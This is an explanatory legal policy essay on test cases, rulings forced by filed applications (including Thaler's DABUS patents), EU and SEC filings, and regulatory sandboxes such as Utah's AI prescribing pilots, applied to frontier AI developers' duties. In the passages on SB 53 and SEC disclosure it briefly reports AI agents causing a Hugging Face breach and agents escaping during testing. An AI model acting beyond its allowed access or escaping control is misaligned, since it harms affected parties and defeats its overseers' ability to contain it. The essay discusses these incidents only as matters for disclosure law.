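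The FCA's sample did not include policies that covered only disease "at the premises", and their holders had to bring their own suits. In December 2025 a policyholders' law firm asked the regulator to stop insurers from relying on time limits that were about to expire. The FCA (2026) refused, calling the circumstances of its 2020 intervention "highly specific and unusual" and saying that policyholders were now using the courts effectively.

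### The Financial Markets Test Case Scheme

The FCA sued under a procedure that the High Court had introduced in October 2015. The procedure had attracted no cases by mid-2017, but the rule-makers extended it and dropped the requirement that an issue matter specifically to the financial markets, as HSF Kramer (2017) reported. FCA v Arch was the first case to use it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Test case concerning Covid-19 business interruption claims becomes the first case to* (2020). The scheme became permanent later in 2020.

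Its conditions are in the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 63AA*. The claim must belong in the Financial List, a group of High Court cases for judges with financial expertise, and must raise an issue of general importance on which the market needs immediate, authoritative guidance. The parties must agree to the proceedings and have opposing interests in the answer, but neither needs to have wronged the other. The judge must be satisfied that someone will properly argue the case for everyone with a stake, and can let trade bodies, regulators or affected third parties join. The parties try to agree the facts, and normally neither pays the other's costs. Two judges can sit together in an important or urgent case.

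The scheme is open to people "actively in business in the relevant market", which does not obviously include a regulator. The framework agreement required the insurers to support the FCA's standing, and the judge admitted the case.

Most disputes over frontier AI would not qualify, because they have nothing to do with finance. Insurance is a possible exception. If insurers and their customers disagreed about whether standard cyber policies cover damage by a developer's own AI agent, the dispute would closely resemble the one over Covid. A ruling would settle whether developers were insured for the damage, but not whether they were liable for it.

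A test case can be slow and go against the regulator even when both sides agree to bring it. In 2007 Britain's Office of Fair Trading and a group of banks agreed to a test case on overdraft charges. The case took more than two years, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that the regulator could not assess whether the charges were fair in the way it had proposed.

### Paying the other side's lawyers

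The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) has plenty of real disputes to use as test cases, but a taxpayer with a good legal point may not be able to afford to take it to judgment. Under its *Test case litigation program*, the ATO pays some or all of the reasonable costs of taxpayers who are litigating against it, if the case would clarify the law for others.

The law on the point must be uncertain, and a ruling must be in the public interest, for instance because technology has changed since the law was written. Funding must also make a difference, which generally means that without it the issue would be argued badly or not litigated at all. The ATO will not pay for disputes that depend only on one taxpayer's facts, or for constitutional challenges to tax laws. A panel of three outside experts and two senior tax officials considers the applications, and its chair decides. The ATO publishes a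 register of the cases it has funded and those it has declined, with its reasons. In 2025 it announced that it would widen the programme as it closed a separate fund for small businesses, according to its *Dispute Resolution Working Group key messages 14 August 2025* (2025).

One worry is that the ATO chooses which cases to fund. It generally refuses funding where a win would give the taxpayer a windfall or clearly defeat the purpose of the law, and those may be the cases it is most afraid of losing. The outside experts and the public register offer some protection, and taxpayers with enough money can still litigate without the ATO's help.

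Frontier AI developers can pay for their own lawyers, so a similar fund would do more for the people who sue them. Public money would let a person with a small claim stay in court for longer, but it could not stop them from accepting a generous settlement offer.

### A fast route written by Congress

The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 restricted how American parties and outside groups could raise and spend money on federal elections. Congress expected a constitutional challenge, so it required challengers to bring their suits before a panel of three judges in Washington, DC. Any appeal went straight to the Supreme Court, and both courts had to give the case priority.

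Senator Mitch McConnell sued on 27 March 2002, the day President George W. Bush signed the Act. The three judges ruled on 2 May 2003, in opinions running to more than 1,600 pages. The Supreme Court heard four hours of argument that September, before its term began, and upheld most of the Act on 10 December. McConnell v. FEC had taken about 20 months, nearly three times as long as FCA v Arch. In January 2010 the Court overruled part of the decision in Citizens United v. FEC, which had reached the justices by the same route.

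Challengers using the fast route still had to show an injury. McConnell objected to a provision on the price of broadcast adverts, but the Court refused to consider his objection because the provision could not affect him until his 2008 re-election campaign. The special procedure also covered only constitutional challenges, so a campaign that accepted the law but could not tell what it meant could not use it.

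Congress used a similar device in the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. Challenges had to start in a federal appeals court, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, less than nine months after President Biden signed it. The justices had heard the case only a week earlier, and they warned that their analysis was narrow because the technology was new and they had little time. A narrow ruling is sensible when a court must decide quickly, but it settles less for everyone else.

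### Keeping the dispute real

A case like FCA v Arch could fail in a US federal court because federal courts reject staged disputes, and the FCA had not bought any of the policies and was not asking for payment. An American version would probably have needed at least one policyholder, such as a café owner, with a rejected claim. The parties could still have agreed on the facts, as American litigants routinely do.

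A legislature can design a law so that something is still at stake when both sides agree about the legal point. In United States v. Windsor (2013), Edith Windsor sought a refund of $363,053 in estate tax, which she had paid because federal law did not recognise her marriage to a woman. The government agreed that this law was unconstitutional but kept the money. The Supreme Court held that the unpaid refund left a real dispute to decide, and lawyers for the House of Representatives defended the law. A statute could provide for both by requiring the authority to collect a modest charge until a court rules and by naming someone else to defend the law if the authority will not.

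An ordinary lawsuit is sometimes enough to settle a dispute over a law. In 1911 the Supreme Court threw out a specially authorised suit by Levi Gritts and other Cherokee citizens. Gritts and others then sued the federal officials carrying out the disputed law, asking for an order to stop them, and in 1912 the Court ruled against the plaintiffs on the merits.

State courts are more accommodating. California's Code of Civil Procedure has long let people in a dispute submit an agreed statement of facts to a court without filing an ordinary lawsuit, if they swear that the dispute is real and that they are acting in good faith. New York has a similar procedure and lets the parties take the case directly to an appeal court. California and New York also have the frontier AI laws that most need interpreting.

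### Whether AI duties fit

FCA v Arch worked because many policyholders had the same few wordings in their contracts, a regulator could sue, and the parties could agree on most of the facts. Frontier AI duties only partly meet these conditions.

Very few companies are large enough to owe all the duties in SB 53, so a ruling would not clear a backlog of claims. But New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of a reportable incident, and their courts would probably pay attention to a reasoned decision from California. Having so few developers involved might also make it easier to reach an agreement.

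The condition about a regulator is harder to meet. The Attorney General would have to bring the case, and because he is already suing OpenAI on other grounds, the company is unlikely to help him prove that it broke another law. A developer that is not in court with the state would be a better partner, though it would have less reason to co-operate than the insurers did. The insurers faced thousands of angry customers and a regulator with wide powers over their business, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Attorney General could make the offer more attractive by making the same promise as the FCA, seeking a token penalty and agreeing not to treat an honest misreading of the law as misconduct.

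How easily the parties could agree on the facts depends on the duty. For the disclosure question, they could probably agree what the agents did in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI and METR have published detailed accounts of it. They might not agree that it "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which is a matter for experts. Assumed facts would help in England, but a California court would still need a real incident. The deployment question has simpler facts, such as how long a company used a model internally and for what. But the most important version of that question concerns EU law, and the Court of Justice refuses to answer questions from contrived disputes. The liability question suits a test case least, because negligence depends heavily on what particular employees knew and did.

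No regulator or legislator appears to have proposed an arranged test case for frontier AI developers, and neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act appears to include a fast route to an appeal court. California's legislature could add one if it takes up OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53. The amendment could let a developer that reports an incident under protest ask a court whether the report was required, and direct the courts to hear the case quickly.

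## Applications filed to force a ruling

California would have to change its law before a developer that reported an incident under protest could rely on a fast answer. Patent and copyright offices already have to decide the applications they receive, so anyone who can pay the filing fee can raise a question by applying. An examiner refused Ananda Chakrabarty's claim to an oil-eating bacterium, and the case reached the US Supreme Court, though he had filed to get the patent rather than to force a ruling.

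An applicant who mainly wants a ruling has to prepare more carefully. The disputed point must be the only possible ground for refusal, because an official with two grounds can use either, and a court may then decide the appeal without ruling on the disputed point. The applicant also needs an outright refusal to appeal against, and so has to turn down any compromise the office offers.

### DABUS at the patent offices

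Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has used this method more persistently than anyone else. He applied for patents on a food container with a fractal surface and on a flashing emergency light, and said that DABUS, an AI system he built, had invented both. In DABUS, one neural network generates variations on what it has learned and another rates how new they are.

Thaler filed first in Britain, in October and November 2018, because its patent office can assess an invention before it asks who the inventor was. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, which runs the campaign, he named DABUS as the inventor only after both inventions had passed this preliminary examination. The press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) records that his request forms stated he was not an inventor. He claimed the patents as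 the machine's owner, on the principle that whoever owns a cow owns its calves. The campaign went on to file in 18 jurisdictions. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship* (2026), a compilation by the UN's intellectual property agency, traces the results.

| Authority | First decision | Later rulings | Can DABUS be the inventor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Patent Office | November 2019 | Appeal boards, December 2021 and February 2026 | No |
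| United Kingdom | December 2019 | Supreme Court, December 2023 | No |
| Germany | March 2020 | Federal Court of Justice, June 2024 | No, but Thaler can name himself and mention DABUS |
| United States | April 2020 | Federal Circuit, 2022; Supreme Court declined to hear the case, April 2023 | No |
| Australia | February 2021 | Federal Court, 2021 (yes); Full Federal Court, April 2022 (no) | No |
| South Africa | July 2021 | None | Its office granted the patent without substantive examination |

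The American and British courts relied on the wording of their statutes. The US Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the Federal Circuit held that the word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The UK Supreme Court also read its statute as requiring a human inventor. It held that owning a machine does not entitle anyone to patent what the machine produces, because the rule that the owner of a cow also owns its calf applies only to physical things.

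In 2021 the Legal Board of Appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO) held that the rule requiring applicants to name the inventor exists mainly to protect that person's rights, and that a machine has no rights to protect or to pass on to its owner. But the board accepted that an invention can be patentable however it came about. The campaign took this to mean that Thaler could name himself.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that only a human can be an inventor, but that a person qualifies if their contribution substantially influenced the result. The German courts let Thaler name himself as inventor and add that he had "caused the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention". He then offered the EPO the same wording, in German, and its Board of Appeal rejected it in February 2026. EPO examiners had already objected that Thaler could not name himself as the inventor in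 a form and attach a note saying that DABUS conceived the invention.

The scholar Daria Kim, whose commentaries WIPO summarises, objects that the German courts never really examined whether Thaler was the inventor. A Swiss court did in June 2025 and concluded that he was, because he had trained DABUS, recognised that its output was a patentable invention and applied for the patent. The British case, on the same facts, ended with no recognised inventor.

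### Two acceptances in July 2021

South Africa and Australia both accepted DABUS as an inventor in July 2021. In Australia, Justice Jonathan Beach reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, a word for whatever performs an action, and so can refer to a person or a thing, as "dishwasher" does. He also thought that nothing in the Patents Act excluded machines and that calling DABUS the inventor did not make it the owner. The Full Federal Court reversed him in April 2022, holding that the law on who may receive a patent presupposes that the invention came from a human mind. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

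Beach ruled yes after the patent office had argued the other side, and he gave reasons that other courts could test. South Africa's office gave no reasons when it published its patent on 28 July. It doesn't examine whether an invention deserves a patent, and Managing IP's *DABUS* noted that someone could still oppose the registration. The Artificial Inventor Project replies that South Africa does check formalities, and that naming the inventor is one. This is a fair point about procedure, but it shows only that an official accepted the form. Saudi Arabia's office also accepted the formalities at first and later rejected the application.

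The South African patent has little effect abroad. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) tells examiners not to accept a claim to an earlier filing date that relies on a foreign application naming only an AI. The campaign counts South Africa, Germany and Switzerland as successes, although the German and Swiss courts held that an AI cannot be an inventor.

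### The concession that made the question clear

Thaler isolated the legal question because the facts were conceded. The UK Supreme Court said that whether DABUS had invented anything by itself was "not in issue". IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), an Australian commentary, contrasts this with Australia's High Court, which was less willing to take the claim at face value. A court can give a clear answer based on a doubtful premise, but the answer covers only cases where the premise is true.

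The concession also defeated Thaler's later attempt to name himself as the inventor. After losing in the Supreme Court, he filed a new form in Britain, but the patent office refused it because it had "clear evidence on file" that he had never believed he was the inventor. The High Court dismissed his appeal in 2025, and the Court of Appeal declined to hear another.

The refusals of Stephen Thaler's patent applications, which named his AI system DABUS as the inventor, give little guidance on the far more common applicant who claims to have invented something with an AI's help. His supporters could say that he had to name DABUS to get a ruling on AI inventors. If he had named himself in 2018, he would probably have received his patents, and nobody would have learned whether an AI can be an inventor.

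### A picture with no human author

Thaler also took the question to the US Copyright Office, using a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as its owner, and wrote on the form that the machine had created it autonomously. The Office refused to register the picture, and a trial judge upheld the refusal in 2023. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously affirmed that decision in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

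The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at what its provisions assume about authors. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's widow or children can inherit certain rights, and a transfer needs a signature. The judges reasoned that these provisions assume a human author. The Copyright Office had also required a human author since 1973, and the judges inferred that Congress adopted this reading when it passed the Act in 1976. Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors of work they pay for. The judges answered that the Act lets a company be "considered the author" of something a human created.

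Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he built and directed the machine. But he had twice told the Office that the picture lacked traditional human authorship. The trial judge held that he had given the argument up "on the record designed by plaintiff from the outset", and since he barely contested that holding on appeal, the D.C. Circuit did not consider the argument. It also did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) called the result, at least as the judges wrote it, "an easy case". Thaler had made it easy by disclaiming human authorship to the Office.

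On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Stephen Thaler's appeal, as Bomboy reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). This ended the case but did not endorse the lower court's ruling, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could take up human authorship in a later case. Federal appeal courts outside Washington can still disagree with the ruling, although the Seventh Circuit had already held that authors must be human.

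### Work people make with AI

The Federal Circuit and the D.C. Circuit both said that their rulings did not cover people who use AI as an aid. Since no court had settled that question for patents, the patent office addressed it in guidance. In February 2024 it told examiners to ask whether a person had contributed significantly, using the "Pannu factors", a test that courts apply to joint inventors. It withdrew this guidance in November 2025, reasoning that an AI cannot be a joint inventor, so the test does not apply when only one human is involved. Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the blog Patent Docs, attribute the change to a new administration, because both versions rest on the same court decisions. They expect examiners to be more generous to applicants.

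Under the current test, a human must have conceived the invention, which means having a "definite and permanent idea" of the whole working thing, not just a general goal or research plan. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a compound that blocks a certain protein, and the model supplies a formula that works. The USPTO guidance treats the model as a tool, like laboratory equipment, which supports her claim to be the inventor. But she had only a goal until the model answered, which weakens that claim. The guidance does not resolve the example, and examiners will rarely have to, because the office generally presumes that the people named on the form are the inventors. The question is more likely to come up years later, if she sues a company for infringement and it argues that the patent has no human inventor.

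Copyright has a better test case in "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a picture Jason Allen made in 2022 with the image generator Midjourney and then edited. According to the law firm McBrayer, Allen says he used more than 600 text prompts. The Copyright Office was willing to register his own contributions if he disclaimed what Midjourney had generated. He refused, which left the dispute open. In September 2024 he filed his *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* in federal court in Colorado, asking the court to declare that the whole picture could be registered.

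In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office argues that prompts supply ideas and Midjourney determines how they are expressed. Its main evidence is that the same prompt produces pictures with different subjects, composition and colours. Allen, the plaintiff, replies that photographers own pictures that depend partly on luck. The Office answers that chance supplied nearly all the expression here, and that a photographer does not own every element in front of the camera.

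Allen still disputes the fact that Thaler conceded, so the court could answer a more useful question in Allen's case, though perhaps only narrowly. The government says the judge should look only at the evidence the Office had and defer to its factual findings. A ruling against Allen could then mean only that the Office reached a reasonable conclusion about one picture. If he wins, the government says, the judge can only tell the Office to reconsider the application. The case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

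### A chimera and a floppy disk

People filed applications like these well before Thaler. In December 1997 Stuart Newman, a cell biologist, applied for a US patent on embryos that combined human and animal cells. He had made none and did not want anyone else to. He and Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against the biotechnology industry, expected to gain either way. A patent would let them stop others from making such creatures until it expired, and a refusal would limit the Chakrabarty decision.

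The patent office eventually refused, objecting that the claims covered human beings, and Newman let the application lapse in 2005 without appealing to a court. An applicant who is content with a refusal has little reason to appeal, so no judge decided how human an organism must be to be unpatentable. Congress has since barred patents on any "human organism" but did not define the term.

In the early 1990s the United States controlled the export of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to show that this rule was absurd. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department said the book was outside its control. Karn then asked about a floppy disk of the code, and the department said the disk was on the munitions list. Since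 the code was the same, only the medium could explain the different answers.

Karn sued, and in 1996 a trial judge ruled for the government. While he was appealing, the government moved most encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and the appeals court sent the case back for the judge to consider the new rules. The government loosened those rules in 2000, before any court had settled Karn's question. His two requests may have achieved more than the lawsuit, because critics could point to the government's contradictory answers.

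### What a frontier developer can file

Exporters can still ask the Commerce Department to classify a product, but the classification would not settle an AI developer's safety duties. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to doing that. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". If the Commission is not persuaded, it must reject the arguments, and the heavier duties in Article 55 apply.

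A provider could challenge a rejection in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline, but under the EU treaties a provider can formally call on the Commission to act and, if it takes no position within two months, sue it for failing to act.

This procedure best suits a developer that used a lot of computing power to train a mediocre model. The Act measures "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models, so a model just over the computing threshold may have a good argument once the leading models are well ahead of it. OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly make that argument for its best model. Any ruling would therefore tend to concern a borderline model, and would help smaller developers but do little to clarify the duties of the largest ones.

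A provider could use Article 52 to raise the deployment question, but only awkwardly. It could notify the Commission of an unreleased model and argue that a model confined to the company poses no systemic risk. The Commission could reply that confinement is a fact about the company, not a characteristic of the model, and reject the argument without deciding whether the Act covers internal use. After the Hugging Face breach, it could also doubt that the model would stay confined. The provider would have to draft its filing more carefully than Thaler did, because if it relied only on confinement, the Commission could cite the filing against it when the model went on sale. Other developers might not learn the reasoning either, because the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models but not the arguments it has accepted or rejected.

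A US developer that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes the main risks to investors. By statute the statement takes effect after 20 days, but companies usually agree to a delay so that SEC staff can comment. The staff might ask how agents could escape during testing, or whether any have already done so. The company answers in writing or changes the text, and the SEC later publishes the letters.

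This could bring out incidents that SB 53 misses. A company is liable to investors if its registration statement leaves out a material fact that it had to include, even if the omission was innocent and the incident killed no one. But "material" means important to a reasonable investor, so an escape that damaged nothing might not qualify, even if it worried safety researchers. The staff also cannot ask about an incident they have never heard of, and they do not decide what California requires. If a developer wrote that it owed no report under SB 53, the staff might ask for its reasons, but their silence would not mean they agreed.

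A company could try to force a formal ruling by refusing to extend the 20-day period after which its registration statement takes effect. The SEC would then have to let the statement take effect or start proceedings to stop it, and the company could appeal a stop order to a federal appeals court. A company that needs banks to sell its shares is unlikely to try this over a paragraph on AI risk.

New York's RAISE Act may offer a better chance to force a ruling once large developers start filing disclosure statements in January 2027. If the state's new office rejected a statement for leaving out an internal model, the developer could ask a state court to review an actual refusal on a point the developer had chosen. California has no equivalent, because SB 53 does not require the state's Office of Emergency Services to tell a developer whether a report was necessary.

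## Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets an authority watch a limited number of real customers use a product instead of judging the product from an application. Some sandboxes relax a rule during the test, as Utah's does for AI systems that prescribe medicine. Others, including those under the EU's AI Act, leave the rules largely in place and help the firm work out how to comply. A regulator that sets a rule aside doesn't have to decide what it means, so the rule can be as unclear after the test as it was before.

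### Britain's financial sandbox

The FCA, which later brought the test case on Covid insurance, opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, who had clinical drug trials in mind.

An applicant has to show that its product falls within the FCA's remit, is genuinely new, would benefit consumers, needs a sandbox and is ready to test. The firm and the FCA then agree on a test plan that covers the number of customers, the test's length, the measures of success and a way to end the test without leaving customers worse off. The FCA also sets safeguards to suit the product. In early tests of money transfers that passed through digital currencies, it made firms guarantee the money and refund anything lost in transit.

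The FCA's sandbox offers firms modest relief. The regulator can give a firm a licence that covers only the test, explain how the FCA's rules apply, waive some of them or promise not to take enforcement action, but it cannot waive an Act of Parliament. At the end of the test, the firm reports its results to the FCA, then seeks full permission, changes the product or drops it.

The first two rounds of the FCA's sandbox drew 146 applications. The FCA accepted 50 firms, of which 41 went on to test. It published general lessons in 2017, but the firms' own reports went only to the regulator, so a competitor with the same legal question learned little from them.

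### What the fundraising studies measured

The best evidence that sandboxes help firms comes from a study of the British scheme by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, published in the *Review of Finance* in 2024. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the economists could compare changes in funding at firms that had entered with changes at firms that had not. Firms in the sandbox raised 15 percent more capital after entry than the comparison firms, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

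The comparison accounts for trends that affected every firm, such as a good year for venture capital, but it accounts less well for selection, because the FCA chose firms it thought promising. The study gives lower regulatory costs and better information for investors as likely reasons for the effect, but it does not rule out that admission worked as a stamp of approval. A separate 2020 study by Jayoung James Goo and Joo-Yeun Heo also linked sandboxes to more venture capital for financial technology.

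None of these figures measures legal clarity. Investors may pay more for a firm that the regulator has chosen even if nobody understands the rules any better. To measure clarity, a researcher would have to count the legal questions the FCA answered and check whether firms outside the sandbox could rely on the answers.

### The EU's version

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox, its own or one it shares with others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to move it to August 2027. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports Parliament's approval of the amendment, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's. Spain started early with a pilot that admitted twelve high-risk systems in 2025.

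A provider and a national authority first agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the aims, methods, conditions and timetable. The authority guides and supervises the test, and can suspend it if the provider cannot reduce a significant risk. Article 58 covers admission, including a three-month limit for deciding on applications. Article 59 comes closest to relaxing a rule, by letting participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for projects of substantial public interest in fields such as health or energy, and only if they isolate the data and delete it afterwards.

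A provider that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what happens in the test, but it remains liable for any damage to other people. If such a firm tests software that ranks job applicants and the software rejects qualified women, the authority could not fine the firm under the Act, but the women could still sue it.

When the test ends, the provider can ask for written proof of what it did, and the authority writes an exit report on the results and lessons. The provider can show both documents to the bodies that later check its product, which must take them "positively into account". Ahern points out that this gives a firm less than following official technical standards, which creates a legal presumption that its product complies. She thinks firms may prefer the standards, particularly if they worry about confidentiality.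 She also thinks differences between national sandboxes could lead firms to choose whichever suits them best.

An exit report becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree, so the wider benefit depends on the authority turning what it learned into general advice. Spain did this in December 2025, when it published 16 guides based partly on its pilot. Such advice does not bind courts, and another member state's authority may interpret the Act differently.

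### How Utah relaxes a rule

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it power to run a sandbox. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires an applicant to show that it has the expertise and money for the test, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, that it can monitor those risks, and that the test is suitably small. The sandbox agreement must specify the test's limits, the safeguards, the regulatory relief, what the firm will tell customers, and what it will report. A test can last 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time.

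Utah's AI office cannot grant relief from a rule unless the agency that enforces it also signs. In medical cases, that agency is usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The first agreement, in December 2024, was with ElizaChat, which makes a wellness app for teenagers. The agreement gave the company 30 days to fix the problem if the app held conversations that only a licensed therapist may have, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

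The agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, goes further. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, the licensing division promises not to enforce the state's ban on unlicensed practice against the AI's renewals, and not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. These promises are in tension with the office's public assurance that the licensing standards for doctors in these pilots are "untouched".

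Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI issue a first prescription. Adults in Utah can get a cream or gel for acne without seeing a doctor. The AI chooses from an approved list based on photographs of the patient's face and answers to health questions. It cannot prescribe pills and must turn away people who are pregnant or have severe acne. As with Doctronic, the relief is from Utah's rules on professional practice, which otherwise allow only licensed people to prescribe.

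Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews the AI's prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a somewhat different schedule for pilots of this kind, in which two physicians approve each prescription at first, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly checks of at least a tenth of prescriptions. A firm cannot move to the next stage on patient numbers alone, because the physicians must also agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time and the AI must never have missed a case it should have blocked. A severe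 injury or critical failure must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to a physician for approval.

Patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. But the clause preserving other people's legal remedies mentions only those "physically harmed" and excludes whatever the regulatory relief covers. Doctronic's contract preserved the remedies of anyone the AI harmed, without requiring physical harm.

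The pilot also leaves open whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised this question with ASCO AI in Oncology and said that a state sandbox can waive state requirements "but not federal ones". Utah's office answers such concerns by saying, correctly, that its agreements do not affect federal authority. Nolla could therefore complete a successful year in Utah without learning whether it needs federal permission to operate there or anywhere else.

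### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about Doctronic's pilot, and the state answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reported that the board complained it had not been consulted beforehand and that the state refused to stop the programme.

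The advocacy group Public Citizen sided with the board. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), it disputed that renewing a prescription is low-risk paperwork, since a patient may have new side effects, a new drug that interacts with the old one or an overdue blood test. Doctronic had argued the opposite in its proposal, describing many renewals as routine and saying doctors often approve them without speaking to the patient. Each description can fit some patients, so the risk depends largely on whether the AI can tell which patients need a doctor.

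The pilot continued, but the state changed it. At first, Doctronic could seek lighter supervision once it had filled 250 prescriptions in total, so refills of a few common drugs could have helped it qualify for lighter supervision of every drug on its list. The state now requires 250 in each group of medications. It also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the system tended to be too cautious. The state has since added outside checks of the company's data, and the medical board now has a working group that discusses new proposals.

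This is reasonable evidence that a sandbox can teach a regulator how to supervise a product. But the state made the most important corrections after the test had begun and after doctors outside the programme had complained. Utah publishes its signed agreements, including the list of approved drugs, and its office reports to the legislature every year. The doctors' complaint would have been much harder to write under an FCA-style sandbox, where the terms are confidential.

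In the pilots, Utah has only agreed not to enforce parts of its licensing law, which leaves open what that law means for AI. A lasting answer has to come from the legislature or the licensing agency, and both can use the pilots' results. Since 2026, the office has also been able to sign a "joint interpretation agreement", the only tool in these sandboxes designed to answer a legal question. It clarifies how a law applies to an AI product without waiving any requirements. The agreement expires when the test ends, and the statute does not require courts to follow it.

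### Texas and Congress

Texas set up its own programme through a law that took effect in January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it and can let a company test an AI system for up to 36 months, three times as long as Utah's first term. An applicant must describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain what it will do if something goes wrong. Participants report every quarter. While the test lasts, the Attorney General and state agencies cannot punish a participant for breaking a rule that the programme has waived.

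Participants in the Texas sandbox must still follow the central prohibitions of the law that created it, which include bans on developing AI intended to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Utah's sandbox statute has no equivalent list, though the state's AI office has excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot so far.

Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal sandbox in September 2025. His SANDBOX Act would let companies ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal regulations for two years at a time, renewable up to a total of ten. It could deal with a problem like Nolla's, since a federal programme can relax federal rules, but it would not relax state statutes such as California's SB 53. The bill does not appear to have become law. For now, a company that wants federal relief has to ask individual agencies, some of which,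 like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, have issued letters for this purpose.

### The case against sandboxes

The law professor Hilary Allen argues in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (*Georgetown Journal of International Law*, 2025) that ten years of financial sandboxes have produced hardly any evidence of benefit to the public. The fundraising studies show only that participants gain, and Cornelli and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that sandboxes improve welfare overall.

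Allen also doubts that regulators learn much from sandboxes. Because firms volunteer, a regulator doesn't see firms that designed their products to comply or that deny the law applies to them. It hears mostly from the firms it has chosen, and may start to want them to succeed. She cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, which found that regulators could resolve most questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had badly underestimated the cost.

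Her strongest example is from Canada, where securities regulators admitted cryptocurrency trading platforms to sandboxes on the understanding that they would later comply in full. Douglas Sarro found that the platforms still could not comply when their time was up. The regulators kept the exemptions in place rather than close businesses that by then had customers and employees. A sandbox of this kind does change the law, but for a few firms and without a public decision.

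Part of Allen's argument against AI sandboxes is out of date. She relies on errors made by chatbots from 2024 and early 2025, and on doubts about whether businesses would find uses for chatbots, but AI agents now do a large share of the programming at the companies that build them. Her argument about investment has held up better. She takes from Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy the idea that loosening rules makes most sense in a stagnant industry, and frontier AI developers have no trouble attracting investment.

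Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whom Allen quotes at length, argues for AI sandboxes. He thinks a statute like the AI Act is slow to pass and hard to change, whereas a regulator can adjust a sandbox as the technology develops. A controlled test can also reveal dangers before a product reaches everyone. Utah's experience gives some support to both claims, since the state tightened Doctronic's conditions within months. Defenders could add that a guidance office can't learn how often an AI misses a dangerous drug interaction in real patients by explaining a rule.

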